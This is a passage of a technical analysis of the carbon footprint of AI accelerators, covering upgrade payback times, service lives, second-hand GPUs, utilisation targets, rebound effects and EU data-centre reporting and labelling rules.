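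New hardware may also be unsuitable for large jobs at first. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* found that nobody had yet completed a large training run on NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, because the rack was unreliable and its software was immature. NVIDIA has since trained a model on 6,144 GB200s.

Electricity shortages can cause longer waits. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceX's AI division was building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its systems fully online. That comes to 1.8 kW for each of the 660,000 new GPUs, close to the 1.7 kW per GPU that operators normally reserve for a GB200 rack. Much of the new hardware could therefore depend on the plant, although the figures don't show how many GPUs were already installed and waiting for power.

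Operators can sometimes power waiting racks from their existing supply, because they usually reserve enough for every rack to draw its maximum at once, which rarely happens. In NVIDIA's tests, software that shares unused power between racks reduced the reservation for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kW, enough to run 39% more racks on the same supply without reducing output. The tests ran inference, and a site that mostly trains models would have less power to spare because its racks draw more on average.

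If a chip waits three months for power and its owner still retires it six years after delivery, it loses about 4% of its working life, and the embodied carbon of each operation rises by about 4%. The wait matters less if the owner keeps the chip three months longer, but by then newer chips may do the same work with much less electricity.

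## When a new accelerator repays its carbon by replacing an old one

If an operator switches off old accelerators and gives their work to a more efficient one, the carbon payback time in hours is

E ÷ (S × c × R),

where E is the new machine's embodied carbon in grams, S is the electricity it saves in kilowatt-hours per exaFLOP, c is the carbon intensity of that electricity in grams per kilowatt-hour, and R is the work the machine does in exaFLOP per hour. A machine that does half as much work therefore takes twice as long to break even. The old machine's embodied carbon doesn't appear, because it is the same whether the machine stays or goes.

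According to Google's figures, a TPU v6e has 692 kg of embodied carbon and uses 0.86 kWh per exaFLOP, which is 1.30 kWh less than the v5e's 2.16 kWh. At its average speed of about 96 TFLOP/s, a v6e performs 0.35 exaFLOP an hour, or about 3,030 a year, as much as four or five v5e chips. Replacing those chips with one v6e saves roughly 3,900 kWh a year.

| Carbon intensity (g CO2e per kWh) | Emissions avoided per year (kg) | Payback at 96 TFLOP/s (years) | Payback at half that rate (years) |
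|---|---|---|---|
| 366 (Google's location-based average, 2023) | 1,440 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 135 (Google's market-based average, 2023) | 530 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 31 (Google's cleanest regions, 2023) | 122 | 5.7 | 11.3 |

In the cleanest regions, a v6e working at its usual rate only just breaks even within a six-year life, and at half that rate it never does. But the 692 kg includes 109 kg for the building. If the v6e uses the old chips' space and power, it needs no new construction, and at its usual rate it breaks even in 4.8 years in the cleanest regions.

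The calculation also assumes that electricity per operation stays constant, but idle chips draw power too. If idle machines use 60% of their average power, as Schneider and colleagues state, halving the work cuts power by only about 20%. Replacing half-used v5e chips with a half-used v6e would then save about 3,150 kWh a year, and at 31 g the v6e would make up for its manufacturing carbon in 7.1 years instead of 11.3. But an operator with too little work could instead switch off half of the v5e chips and keep the rest busy. Compared with that, a half-used v6e would save only about 1,190 kWh a year and take 19 years to break even.

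Fleet averages may also overstate the newer chip's advantage. When Schneider and colleagues ran the same two training jobs on the v5e and v6e, the v6e used 36% less electricity per step for one job and 26% less for the other, whereas the fleet averages imply a 60% saving. For machines running these jobs continuously, payback would take 1.1 and 1.4 years at 366 g, and 13 and 17 years at 31 g. Two jobs are a small sample, but Schneider and colleagues suggest that some of the fleet-wide gain may come from lower idle power. In the second job, the v6e also performed about 29% more operations per step than the v5e, so a comparison per operation overstated its advantage.

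### Upgrades between GPU generations

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023 for servers with NVIDIA P100, V100 and A100 GPUs, which are successive generations. They trained 15 models for language, vision and cancer research, then compared emissions over five years with and without an upgrade. The emissions saved by upgrading offset the manufacturing emissions in under half a year at a grid carbon intensity of 400 g per kilowatt-hour, under a year at 200 g, and about five years or more at 20 g. Upgrading directly from the P100 to the A100 took the least time, because it improved performance by 62.5% on average, compared with 35.9% from the V100 to the A100.

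These payback times are probably too short. Li and colleagues estimate that a GPU's embodied carbon is comparable to that of a memory module or storage drive, which they put at 5 to 25 kg. ADEME's later figure for an A100 card is 126 kg. The payback times also leave out transport and any extra building or cooling capacity the new servers need.

The researchers held the grid's carbon intensity at 200 g/kWh and varied the share of time the GPUs were in use. They tested 40%, based on records from production clusters, as well as levels 1.5 times higher (60%) and lower (about 27%). One year after an upgrade from the V100 to the A100 for language models, emissions were about 20% lower than without the upgrade at the two higher levels of use. At the lowest level, the upgrade had only just broken even.

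Li and colleagues conclude that carbon intensity matters more than usage, since it can change the payback time by several years. They reach this conclusion partly because they varied carbon intensity over a wider range. Halving either one doubles the payback time in the formula, but their dirtiest grid had 20 times the carbon intensity of their cleanest, while their highest usage was only 2.25 times their lowest. Real grids do differ this much, so an operator with several sites can usually save more carbon by upgrading first where electricity is dirtiest than where GPUs are busiest.

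### Counting the whole server

The estimate of embodied carbon affects payback just as directly, and it can change whether the new accelerator repays its carbon. *SCARIF* compares a 2017 Dell server containing one V100 with a 2020 model containing one A100. For the same image-recognition work, the A100 is busy for only 62% as long as the V100, and annual server electricity use falls from 2,365 to 1,304 kWh.

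Making the whole new server emits an estimated 2,542 kg. Across four US states, the paper's estimated payback time ranges from 4.2 years in Texas, where the grid's carbon intensity is 438 g per kWh, to 9.8 years in New York, where it is 188 g. Even the shortest payback time is longer than the server's expected four-year life. Using the chip-level model ACT, the new server's embodied carbon is estimated at only about 70 kg, which gives a payback time of less than a year in all four states.

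The inputs *SCARIF* gives actually imply a payback time of 5.5 to 12.7 years, which makes the upgrade look even worse. But this result depends heavily on each server having only one GPU, because all of the electricity saving comes from the GPU and most of the embodied carbon comes from the rest of the server. If the new server held eight A100s, and each extra one added 165 kg of embodied carbon (*SCARIF*'s figure for a V100), it would save eight times as much electricity for about 45% more embodied carbon, and payback would take 1.0 to 2.3 years. A real eight-GPU server needs a larger host, so payback would take somewhat longer.

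Operators can also keep the host and replace only the GPUs. *EcoServe* (2025), a design for lower-carbon inference systems, models hosts that last nine years with GPUs that last three. Over ten years, this emits about 16% less than replacing both every four years. The estimate assumes that GPU energy efficiency doubles every 3.5 years and that a GPU has 120 kg of embodied carbon, compared with 800 kg for the host. NVIDIA's higher figures of 164 and 284 kg per GPU would make frequent GPU replacement less attractive. An old host also may not suit a new accelerator. For example, Google gives a v5e host a third of the memory of a v6e host.

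### When the newer machine saves nothing

A new machine cannot repay its manufacturing carbon if it uses more electricity than the one it replaces, as some do, at least for certain work. In *CarbonSim*, Hans, Zhao and Lee (2026) measured desktop and laptop computers from 2009 to 2022. They found that a 2020 machine used less electricity than a 2022 one at low utilisation, but more at high utilisation. Newer processors often have more cores and larger caches, which can raise their power draw under light loads.

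Simulations by Hans and colleagues favoured keeping old machines where electricity was clean, as in Quebec at 42 g, and upgrading where it was carbon-heavy, as in Queensland at 579 g. They tested no accelerators, so the results show only that light loads can cancel a newer machine's advantage. They also assigned each old machine a share of its own embodied carbon, which is irrelevant to whether to replace it. One of their two accounting rules puts more of a machine's embodied carbon in its early years, which makes new machines look worse without changing actual emissions.

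Whether a new accelerator repays its carbon can depend on the task. Xue, Chang and Huang (2026), in *Auto-Scaling Heterogeneous Neural Processing Units for Energy and Cost-Efficient LLM Serving*, simulated language models running on chips based on four TPU versions. The v6e used the least electricity to read a user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic. The older v5p used the least to write the answer, which depends mainly on memory, because the v5p can move about 37% more data per joule. A v6e that replaced a v5p would repay its carbon on the first task but not on the second. *EcoServe* reports a similar result for NVIDIA's chips. The A100 consistently did better than the newer H100 at writing answers with a 27-billion-parameter model, although the H100 did better at reading long prompts.

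### How long to keep a chip

An operator that replaces chips regularly has to choose how often. Replacing a chip every L years causes embodied emissions of E ÷ L per year. Keeping it longer means using more electricity than the latest chip would need. If a new chip's electricity emits O kilograms a year and energy per operation falls by a fraction g each year, the average excess over the chip's life is g × O × L ÷ 2. The sum of the two is lowest when

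L = √(2E ÷ (g × O)).

*EcoServe* assumes that efficiency doubles every 3.5 years, so energy per operation falls by about 18% a year. At that rate, the v6e's best service life is about 2.8 years at 366 g and 4.6 years at 135 g. The formula is too rough for much longer lives, because the excess can't keep growing at the same rate. The formula does show that utilisation affects the best service life less than it affects payback time. If a chip does half the work and uses half the electricity, its payback time doubles but its best service life rises by only about 40%.

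More detailed models give similar or longer lives. Xue and colleagues find that total emissions over ten years are lowest when TPUs serve for at least three to six years, depending on the workload. If operators replaced the chips every year, manufacturing would account for 70% to almost 99% of emissions. *ReGate* (2025), which describes a way to cut power to unused parts of a chip, gives a best life of four to eight years for ordinary chips and five to nine for chips with the power-saving feature. Chips that waste less electricity leave less for a replacement to save, so keeping them longer lowers total emissions. *ReGate* assumes a carbon intensity of 62 g per kilowatt-hour when estimating operational emissions, and the best life would be shorter on a more carbon-heavy grid.

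Physical wear seems unlikely to prevent longer service. *EcoServe* estimates that an ordinary server processor at 20% utilisation ages by only 0.8 years over five years of use. However, *Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers* cites evidence that servers slow down as they age, and so use more electricity per task.

Keeping an old GPU in service longer saves carbon only if the operator buys fewer new GPUs as a result, but studies of individual jobs often present longer service as a saving in itself. *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (2025) varies the life of an older NVIDIA GPU, the T4, from four to eight years and finds that embodied carbon's share of emissions falls as the life lengthens, especially on clean grids. *GreenLLM* (2024) pairs T4s with newer A100s and finds larger savings when it assumes a longer life for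 the old GPUs. Both results come from spreading the same manufacturing carbon over more years.

Manufacturers release new AI chips more often than operators should replace them under any of these models. Xue and colleagues put the interval between releases at one to two years, and Meta announced the second generation of its accelerator less than a year after the first. In *Intergenerational Embodied Carbon*, Plotnik, Ganesan and colleagues (2024) warn that short intervals leave little time to amortise each generation's manufacturing carbon. They propose adding the old generation's remaining "legacy carbon" to its successor's footprint.

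Legacy carbon is useful for deciding how often to design a new chip, since a company can still avoid those emissions, but it is misleading for an operator that already owns the old chips. Operators can also keep using the previous generation after a new release. Google assumes a six-year life for its TPUs, although Cao, Guo and colleagues estimate that data centres typically retire GPUs after about three years, in line with their warranties.

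### Second-hand GPUs

Another owner can keep using retired GPUs. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster called the DumpsterCluster from 128 second-hand V100s and other second-hand parts, including the servers, and ran language models on it for a year. The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, compared with $600,000 for a new system with eight B200s.

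The table shows emissions in grams per million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The B200 figures include manufacturing emissions, while the V100 figures exclude them because those GPUs already exist.

| Model size and electricity | New B200s | Second-hand V100s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, average Chinese grid | 1.84 | 6.65 |
| 8 billion parameters, wind power | 0.07 | 0.11 |
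| 70 billion parameters, average Chinese grid | 24.6 | 985 |
| 70 billion parameters, wind power | 0.61 | 16.9 |

The V100s emitted more in every case, even on wind power at about 10 g per kilowatt-hour. The gap was much larger for the 70-billion-parameter model because each V100 has only 16 GB of memory. Cao and colleagues had to spread the model across many GPUs, and 16 V100s produced only 189 tokens a second, compared with about 37,000 for eight B200s.

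For the smaller model on wind power, the B200's lead over the V100s depends on how busy it is. Its total is 0.07 g, compared with 0.11 g for the V100s, but these figures assume constant work for five years. Comparing the two electricity supplies suggests that manufacturing accounts for about 0.04 g of the B200's total. If the B200 did half as much work, that part would double and its total would reach about 0.11 g, matching the V100s even without counting idle power. Cao and colleagues estimate only 75 kg for making the B200's die and memory. Using NVIDIA's 284 kg per GPU would raise the B200's total with constant work to about 0.09 g, still below the V100s' total.

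The old hardware was fairly reliable. Of 58 incidents during the year, 50 needed only a reset. The other eight required new parts, and only one of these required a new GPU. Cao and colleagues had tested the GPUs beforehand to remove weak ones and kept 10% more than they needed.

Second-hand GPUs are attractive mainly because they are cheap. On Chinese electricity, the cluster of 128 old GPUs ran the smaller model for as little as a sixth of the cost of an H100. Reuse avoids manufacturing emissions if the buyer would otherwise have bought new GPUs. If the buyer couldn't have afforded new ones, reuse avoids no emissions and adds the old GPUs' electricity use to the total.

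### New chips that replace nothing

Most new accelerators add capacity instead of replacing old ones, so they have no payback time in this sense. Xue and colleagues note that cloud operators don't retire old chips as soon as new ones arrive, so several generations run side by side. *Characterizing the Intergenerational Carbon Footprint of AI Infrastructure* (Verheyden and Eeckhout, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the newest chips run the latest models and older chips continue to run older models.

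In one scenario for three TPU versions, the v4i, v5e and v6e, each generation gets just enough chips to do the same amount of work as the first. Using Google's location-based carbon intensity, the electricity for that work emits about 44 kg a month on a v4i, 37 kg on v5e chips and 15 kg on v6e chips. Replacing each generation with the next would therefore cut monthly emissions from electricity by about two-thirds, but keeping all three running would more than double them, to 96 kg.

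Verheyden and Eeckhout include manufacturing emissions, spread over the months since each generation arrived, and find that total monthly emissions rise by a factor of 1.44 from the v4i to the v6e. They call this the fixed-work scenario, but the three generations together do three times the original work. The increase therefore comes from the extra work, since the v6e emits about a third as much per operation as the v4i.

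In a second scenario, the work given to each new generation grows about 4.5-fold a year, as fast as the computing used to train the largest AI models, and monthly emissions rise 359-fold. This is a poor estimate of any company's growth, because it applies the growth of the largest training runs to everything the chips do. But it shows how little a threefold improvement in efficiency can offset when the work rises several hundredfold.

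An efficient chip is still the better choice for a company that has already decided to expand. One v6e does the work of four or five v5e chips, which together would have about 1,870 kg of embodied carbon, and it uses 60% less electricity than they would. Its total emissions are therefore lower from the start, with no extra manufacturing carbon to offset. But if the company's existing chips keep running, the v6e still adds 692 kg from manufacturing and construction, plus about 960 kg a year from electricity at 366 g per kilowatt-hour.

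## What a utilisation target does to total emissions

When a fleet's utilisation rises, the embodied carbon of each operation falls by the share

1 − (old utilisation ÷ new utilisation),

as long as the chips stay in service for the same time. Going from 30% to 40% cuts it by 25%, but going from 70% to 80% cuts it by only 12.5%. A target therefore means little without its starting point.

Higher utilisation spreads embodied carbon over more work, as longer service does. If an accelerator works at a constant speed, it does as much work in four years at 60% as in eight years at 30%, so the embodied carbon per operation is the same. The busier chip also uses less electricity for that work. An H100 that always has a program loaded would use about 16,400 kWh over four years at 60%, and 20,600 kWh over eight years at 30%.

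For a fixed amount of work, higher utilisation reduces the number of accelerators a company needs by the same share as it reduces embodied carbon per operation. Work that takes 10,000 accelerators at 30% utilisation takes 5,000 at 60%. If these are TPU v5p chips, with about 1.1 tonnes of embodied carbon each, buying 5,000 fewer avoids about 5,500 tonnes. A company that already owns all 10,000 avoids none of these emissions and can save embodied carbon only on its next order.

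### One target, different totals

The table compares four fleets of H100s over six years, using 600 kg of embodied carbon per chip and Google's location-based average of 345 g per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out electricity for hosts and cooling.

| Fleet | Work done | Embodied carbon (tonnes) | Carbon from electricity (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips at 30% | 1 | 6,000 | 53,400 | 59,400 |
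| 5,000 chips at 60% | 1 | 3,000 | 42,300 | 45,300 |
| 10,000 chips, half at 60% and half switched off | 1 | 6,000 | 42,300 | 48,300 |
| 10,000 chips at 60% | 2 | 6,000 | 84,600 | 90,600 |

A company running 10,000 chips at 30% utilisation can reach a 60% target by cutting the fleet to 5,000 chips or by doubling the work it runs on all 10,000. Emissions per unit of work fall by 24% either way. Total emissions also fall by 24% if the company halves the fleet, but they rise by 53% if it doubles the work. With electricity at 31 g per kWh, as in Google's cleanest regions, the total would fall by 37% or rise by 26%.

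Halving the fleet is an ideal case, because average utilisation doesn't show how many chips a company needs at its busiest. If 7,000 of the 10,000 accelerators are working on weekday afternoons and hardly any at night, 5,000 can do the same work only if the company can delay much of the afternoon's load. It can often delay training jobs, but not users' requests.

A growing company can save embodied carbon without shrinking its fleet by ordering fewer new accelerators. Wu and colleagues report that Facebook's capacity for AI training grew 2.9-fold in a year and a half, or about a doubling every year. Raising utilisation from 30% to 60% would have covered roughly one year of that growth. The company could not have done the same the next year, because another doubling would have required 120% utilisation.

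### The dispute over sunk carbon

A utilisation target usually applies to machines that a company already owns. Bashir and colleagues argue for scheduling jobs on such machines by their electricity alone, and illustrate this with a two-server data centre. They give figures in grams of CO2 per year for each point of benchmark performance.

| | 2019 server | 2023 server |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied carbon | 0.11 | 0.45 |
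| Carbon from electricity | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Combined score | 0.94 | 1.01 |

A scheduler that minimises the combined score picks the 2019 server. But the company has already bought both servers, so their embodied carbon comes to 0.56 wherever the job runs. With electricity included, the total is 1.39 on the old server and 1.12 on the new one. Choosing the server with the better score therefore raises the data centre's emissions by 24%.

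Bashir and colleagues also modelled an academic data centre at MIT with 740 servers, 15 types of processor and an average server age of 9.5 years. The combined score ranked the second most energy-efficient processor seventh because of its high embodied carbon. Scheduling by that score raised total emissions by up to nearly 30%, and by more than 5% whenever utilisation was between 27% and 78%. The simplified model places each job once, counts embodied carbon only for the processors, and assumes very clean electricity, at 10 g per kilowatt-hour.

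The conflict is less likely between Google's accelerators. By Schneider and colleagues' fleet averages, the five TPUs rank in the same order on embodied carbon per operation and electricity per operation, from the v6e (best) to the v4i (worst), so a scheduler would choose the same chip by either measure. The conflict returns if the operator treats an old chip's embodied carbon as fully amortised and counts it as zero. A v5e would then appear to emit less than a v6e wherever electricity emits less than about 29 g per kilowatt-hour, although it uses 2.5 times as much electricity for the same work.

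The main reply is that current use affects future purchases. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (Kamatar, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) argues that users who insist on the newest hardware push computing centres to replace machines sooner. It proposes charging each job for its electricity and for a share of embodied carbon that is highest when the machine is new. Each year, the centre would charge users for 40% of the embodied carbon not yet charged. For an accelerator with 600 kg of embodied carbon, it would charge 240 kg in the first year, 144 kg in the second and about 86 kg in the third.

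| Year of service | Equal shares over five years (kg) | Accelerated depreciation (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 240 |
| 2 | 120 | 144 |
| 3 | 120 | 86 |
| 4 | 120 | 52 |
| 5 | 120 | 31 |

A user is assigned about 27 g of embodied carbon for an hour on the machine in the first year and less than 4 g in the fifth. After five years, 47 kg has not been assigned to any user.

Kamatar and colleagues' results show the risk that Bashir and colleagues describe. In one test, the electricity for a small calculation caused 2.1 mg of emissions on a three-year-old desktop and 1.2 mg on a one-year-old server. With accelerated depreciation, the total charge was 2.7 mg for the desktop and 2.8 mg for the server, so a user minimising the charge would choose the desktop.

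The same thing happened in a simulation of about 142,000 jobs on four systems. Users who chose the system with the lowest carbon charge used 50% more electricity than users who minimised a charge based on energy. Their emissions from electricity were 90% higher, even though the total carbon charged to them was 29% lower. For the carbon charge to reduce real emissions, smaller hardware purchases would have to deliver nearly half of the apparent saving in embodied carbon. The simulation uses a fixed set of machines, so it can't test whether this would happen.

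Demand influences what computing centres buy, so Kamatar and colleagues have identified a real gap in rules based only on electricity. But using older machines adds emissions immediately, while the purchases it avoids are uncertain and may be years away. A centre can avoid purchases more reliably by considering utilisation when it decides whether to buy.

### Why company reports don't show amortisation

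Because the corporate standard counts manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase, a growing company's reported figure can be far above the amortised one. Suppose a company buys 10,000 TPU v5p chips in its first year and doubles its order every year. In the fifth year it buys 160,000 chips and reports 176,000 tonnes for them. If it spread each order's emissions over six years of service, it would report about 57,000 tonnes that year. The two methods give the same annual figure only after purchases have been steady for six years.

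If a company doubles the utilisation of its existing chips, its reported manufacturing emissions don't change, and its electricity emissions go up. Any benefit comes later, when the company orders fewer new chips, but a reader of its emissions report can't tell whether the smaller order is due to higher utilisation or lower demand. To make the effect visible, the company would need to publish, alongside its emissions, how much computing it did and how many accelerators it bought.

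### Rebound

Rebound is the part of an expected saving that is lost because an improvement leads people to use more. In the example with H100s, moving from 30% to 60% utilisation cuts emissions per unit of work by 24%. If the company then does 31% more work and buys enough chips for it, total emissions return to where they started. With electricity at 31 g per kilowatt-hour, the company would have to do 59% more work to cancel the saving.

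Wu and colleagues describe Facebook's experience as an example of Jevons' paradox, in which greater efficiency encourages so much new use that total consumption rises. Improvements to models, software, data centres and chips cut the power needed for AI by an average of 20% every six months. Wu and colleagues report a net reduction of 28.5% over two years, but the company's total electricity demand for AI kept rising, so the 28.5% must be relative to the power Facebook would have needed without the improvements.

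Facebook's figures show that growth outpaced efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the growth. The company was adding new AI features and much larger models, and it might have expanded almost as fast with less efficient systems. Only the additional use that efficiency made possible counts as rebound, and the totals don't isolate it.

*Efficiency Is Not Enough* (2025), an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains how rebound could arise during experimentation. A researcher who makes a model train faster on one GPU may use the saved time to train longer, add data or try more settings. The larger search can use more energy than a smaller search with the slower model. This is plausible, especially where researchers have more ideas than computing time, but the article doesn't estimate how common or large the effect is.

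Another objection in the article is that efficiency mainly reduces operational emissions, so embodied emissions become a larger share of the total. This objection is weaker for utilisation than for most kinds of efficiency, because a company that gets more work from each chip can buy fewer chips.

That option matters less when accelerators are scarce. If a company buys every chip it can get and still has jobs waiting, each hour it frees goes to the next job. Its purchases stay the same and its electricity use rises, as in the fleet of 10,000 chips at 60%. Even if the company cancelled an order, the manufacturer could sell the chips to another customer. Manufacturing emissions would fall only if demand dropped far enough for factories to make fewer chips.

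Higher utilisation can still be worthwhile during a shortage. If the company would eventually have bought another 10,000 H100s and run all 20,000 at 30%, its emissions would have reached 118,800 tonnes. Doing the same work on 10,000 chips at 60% emits 90,600 tonnes. The company has saved 28,200 tonnes if the extra work would have happened anyway, but added 31,200 if it would not.

### How a target can backfire

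The simplest way to raise utilisation is to run jobs that nobody needs, which increases total emissions. If the owner of an H100 spreads its 600 kg of embodied carbon over six years, each idle hour accounts for 11.4 g. Taking the GPU from idle with a program loaded to full load raises its power by 574 W, which adds 198 g of emissions an hour at 345 g per kilowatt-hour. An unneeded job therefore emits 17 times the embodied carbon it appears to put to use.

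Sharing accelerators can also improve the figures without getting more done. Suppose two jobs would each take ten hours alone on a GPU, but both take 22 hours when they share it. The GPU is busy throughout, and twice as many jobs have access to it, but running them one after the other would have finished both two hours sooner.

A separate utilisation target for each type of chip gives operators a reason to keep old, inefficient chips busy. Running work on a v5e instead of a v6e uses an extra 1.30 kWh per exaFLOP, or 476 g of CO2e at Google's 2023 location-based average. If the v6e has room for the work, the operator would emit less by leaving it there and switching off the v5e, even though the v5e's utilisation would fall to zero.

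An operator could also reach a target by scrapping spare chips. If it has 10,000 accelerators at 48% utilisation, scrapping 2,000 idle ones raises utilisation to 60%. This saves the electricity those chips were drawing, but so would switching them off. If demand later recovers and the operator replaces them, manufacturing the replacements causes emissions that keeping the old chips would have avoided.

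### Choosing what to target

The best target depends on which decisions it should influence. The table shows how four changes typically affect three possible targets. MFU here is the average for running jobs.

| Change | Allocation rate | MFU | Carbon per useful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers reserve GPUs overnight but don't use them | Rises | No change | Rises |
| A team stops a failed experiment early | Falls | No change | Falls |
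| Engineers fix slow data loading | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| A team switches to a slower number format for no benefit | Rises | Usually rises | Rises |

Allocation moves in the wrong direction in all four cases. Operators can use it to check whether chips are available, but rewarding a high allocation rate encourages people to hold on to chips. MFU moves in the right direction only when engineers fix data loading, and it usually rises when they switch to a slower format.

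Carbon per useful result rewards the right choice each time, but somebody has to define a useful result. This is fairly easy for repeated work, such as retraining a translation model every week to the same quality, but much harder for research. Even with a good definition, carbon per result can fall while total emissions rise, so a company that wants to reduce its total emissions also needs a limit on them.

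A utilisation target is most useful for reducing embodied carbon when managers apply it to requests for new chips. Suppose a team with 2,000 TPU v5p chips at 30% utilisation asks for 1,000 more. Raising the existing chips to 45% would provide the same computing and avoid about 1,100 tonnes of embodied carbon. The manager can check whether 45% is realistic before placing the order, while the emissions are still avoidable.

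Charging researchers for what they use is another option. Kamatar and colleagues surveyed 316 users of large scientific computers and found that 73% of those who answered knew how much machine time their jobs took, but only 27% knew how much energy the jobs used. Most users have a limited budget of machine time, so they have a reason to track it.

Kamatar and colleagues base a job's charge on the average of the energy it uses and the energy it would have used at the machine's full rated power. A charge based only on energy used would be low for someone who reserved a machine and left it idle. A job that holds a 700 W GPU for ten hours and draws 300 W uses 3 kWh and is charged for 5 kWh. If the user fixes a bottleneck and the job takes five hours at 600 W, it still uses 3 kWh but is charged for only 3.25 kWh, because it frees the GPU sooner.

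Kamatar and colleagues tested this charge in an online game in which 90 people assigned jobs to four machines. Players charged for energy used 1,928 kWh on average, about 40% less than the 3,262 kWh used by players charged for time. Showing players their energy use without charging for it made no significant difference. Much of the saving came from finishing fewer jobs. Players charged for energy finished 9.7 on average, compared with 14.5 for those charged for time, and used only about 12% less energy per job. The researchers could not give the groups exactly equivalent budgets, but they found that players charged for energy also used less than others who had finished the same number of jobs.

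### What European rules measure

The European Union requires data centres to report their energy use but not how fully they use their servers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* applies to sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. Each year, their operators report the equipment's rated power, the electricity it used, and the servers' total capacity according to a standard performance test. Capacity describes what the servers could do, so the figure is the same whether they are busy or idle.

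Dividing the equipment's average power by its rated power gives a rough estimate of utilisation, but overstates it for an idle site. A site full of H100s with programs always loaded would draw about 17% of its rated power if the GPUs did no work, 42% if they worked 30% of the time and 67% if they worked 60% of the time. Outsiders can't make even this comparison for a single site, because the Commission keeps individual reports confidential and publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU.

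Some operators would also struggle to report utilisation because they don't control the servers. In a colocation data centre, customers install their own machines and the operator provides space, power and cooling. The regulation lets these operators collect figures from their customers through an anonymous system, and a duty to report utilisation would probably need a similar system.

The EU is adding a public sustainability label for data centres. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the July 2026 draft grades sites from A to G on power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE). Neither measure depends on whether the computing is useful, because PUE is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, and WUE is the water the site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy.

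PUE can even get worse when an operator cuts waste. Suppose a site's servers use 10 GWh a year and its cooling and other systems use 2.4 GWh, giving a PUE of 1.24 and a grade of B. The operator switches off idle servers, which reduces server use to 8 GWh. Consumption by cooling and other systems falls by a smaller share, to 2.1 GWh, because some of it is fixed. Total energy use drops by 19%, yet PUE rises to 1.26 and the grade falls to C. Running pointless jobs would increase energy use but improve PUE.

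The Commission put the rating scheme forward on 21 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council would have two months to examine it. Linklaters expects the first labels by 15 August 2027. The scheme sets no minimum standard, but the Commission must review it by the end of 2028 and may then add measures of how well computing equipment performs.

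Minimum standards may come separately. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) announces a consultation open until 14 December 2026 and a legislative proposal planned for the second quarter of 2027. An earlier study for the Commission, EY, AIT & Borderstep Institute's *Assessment of next steps to promote the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), used data from 748 sites and recommended minimum standards for PUE, WUE and the share of renewable energy. Operators already report these measures, which makes the standards easier to check, but the standards leave out server utilisation.

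EUDCA, the European data-centre operators' association, has suggested also considering ITEUsv, an existing measure of server utilisation. ITEUsv averages how busy the servers' CPUs are, so it would be a poor guide to utilisation in an AI data centre, where the CPUs can be nearly idle while the accelerators work at full power. A useful rule for such sites would need readings from the accelerators, averaged over every one installed.
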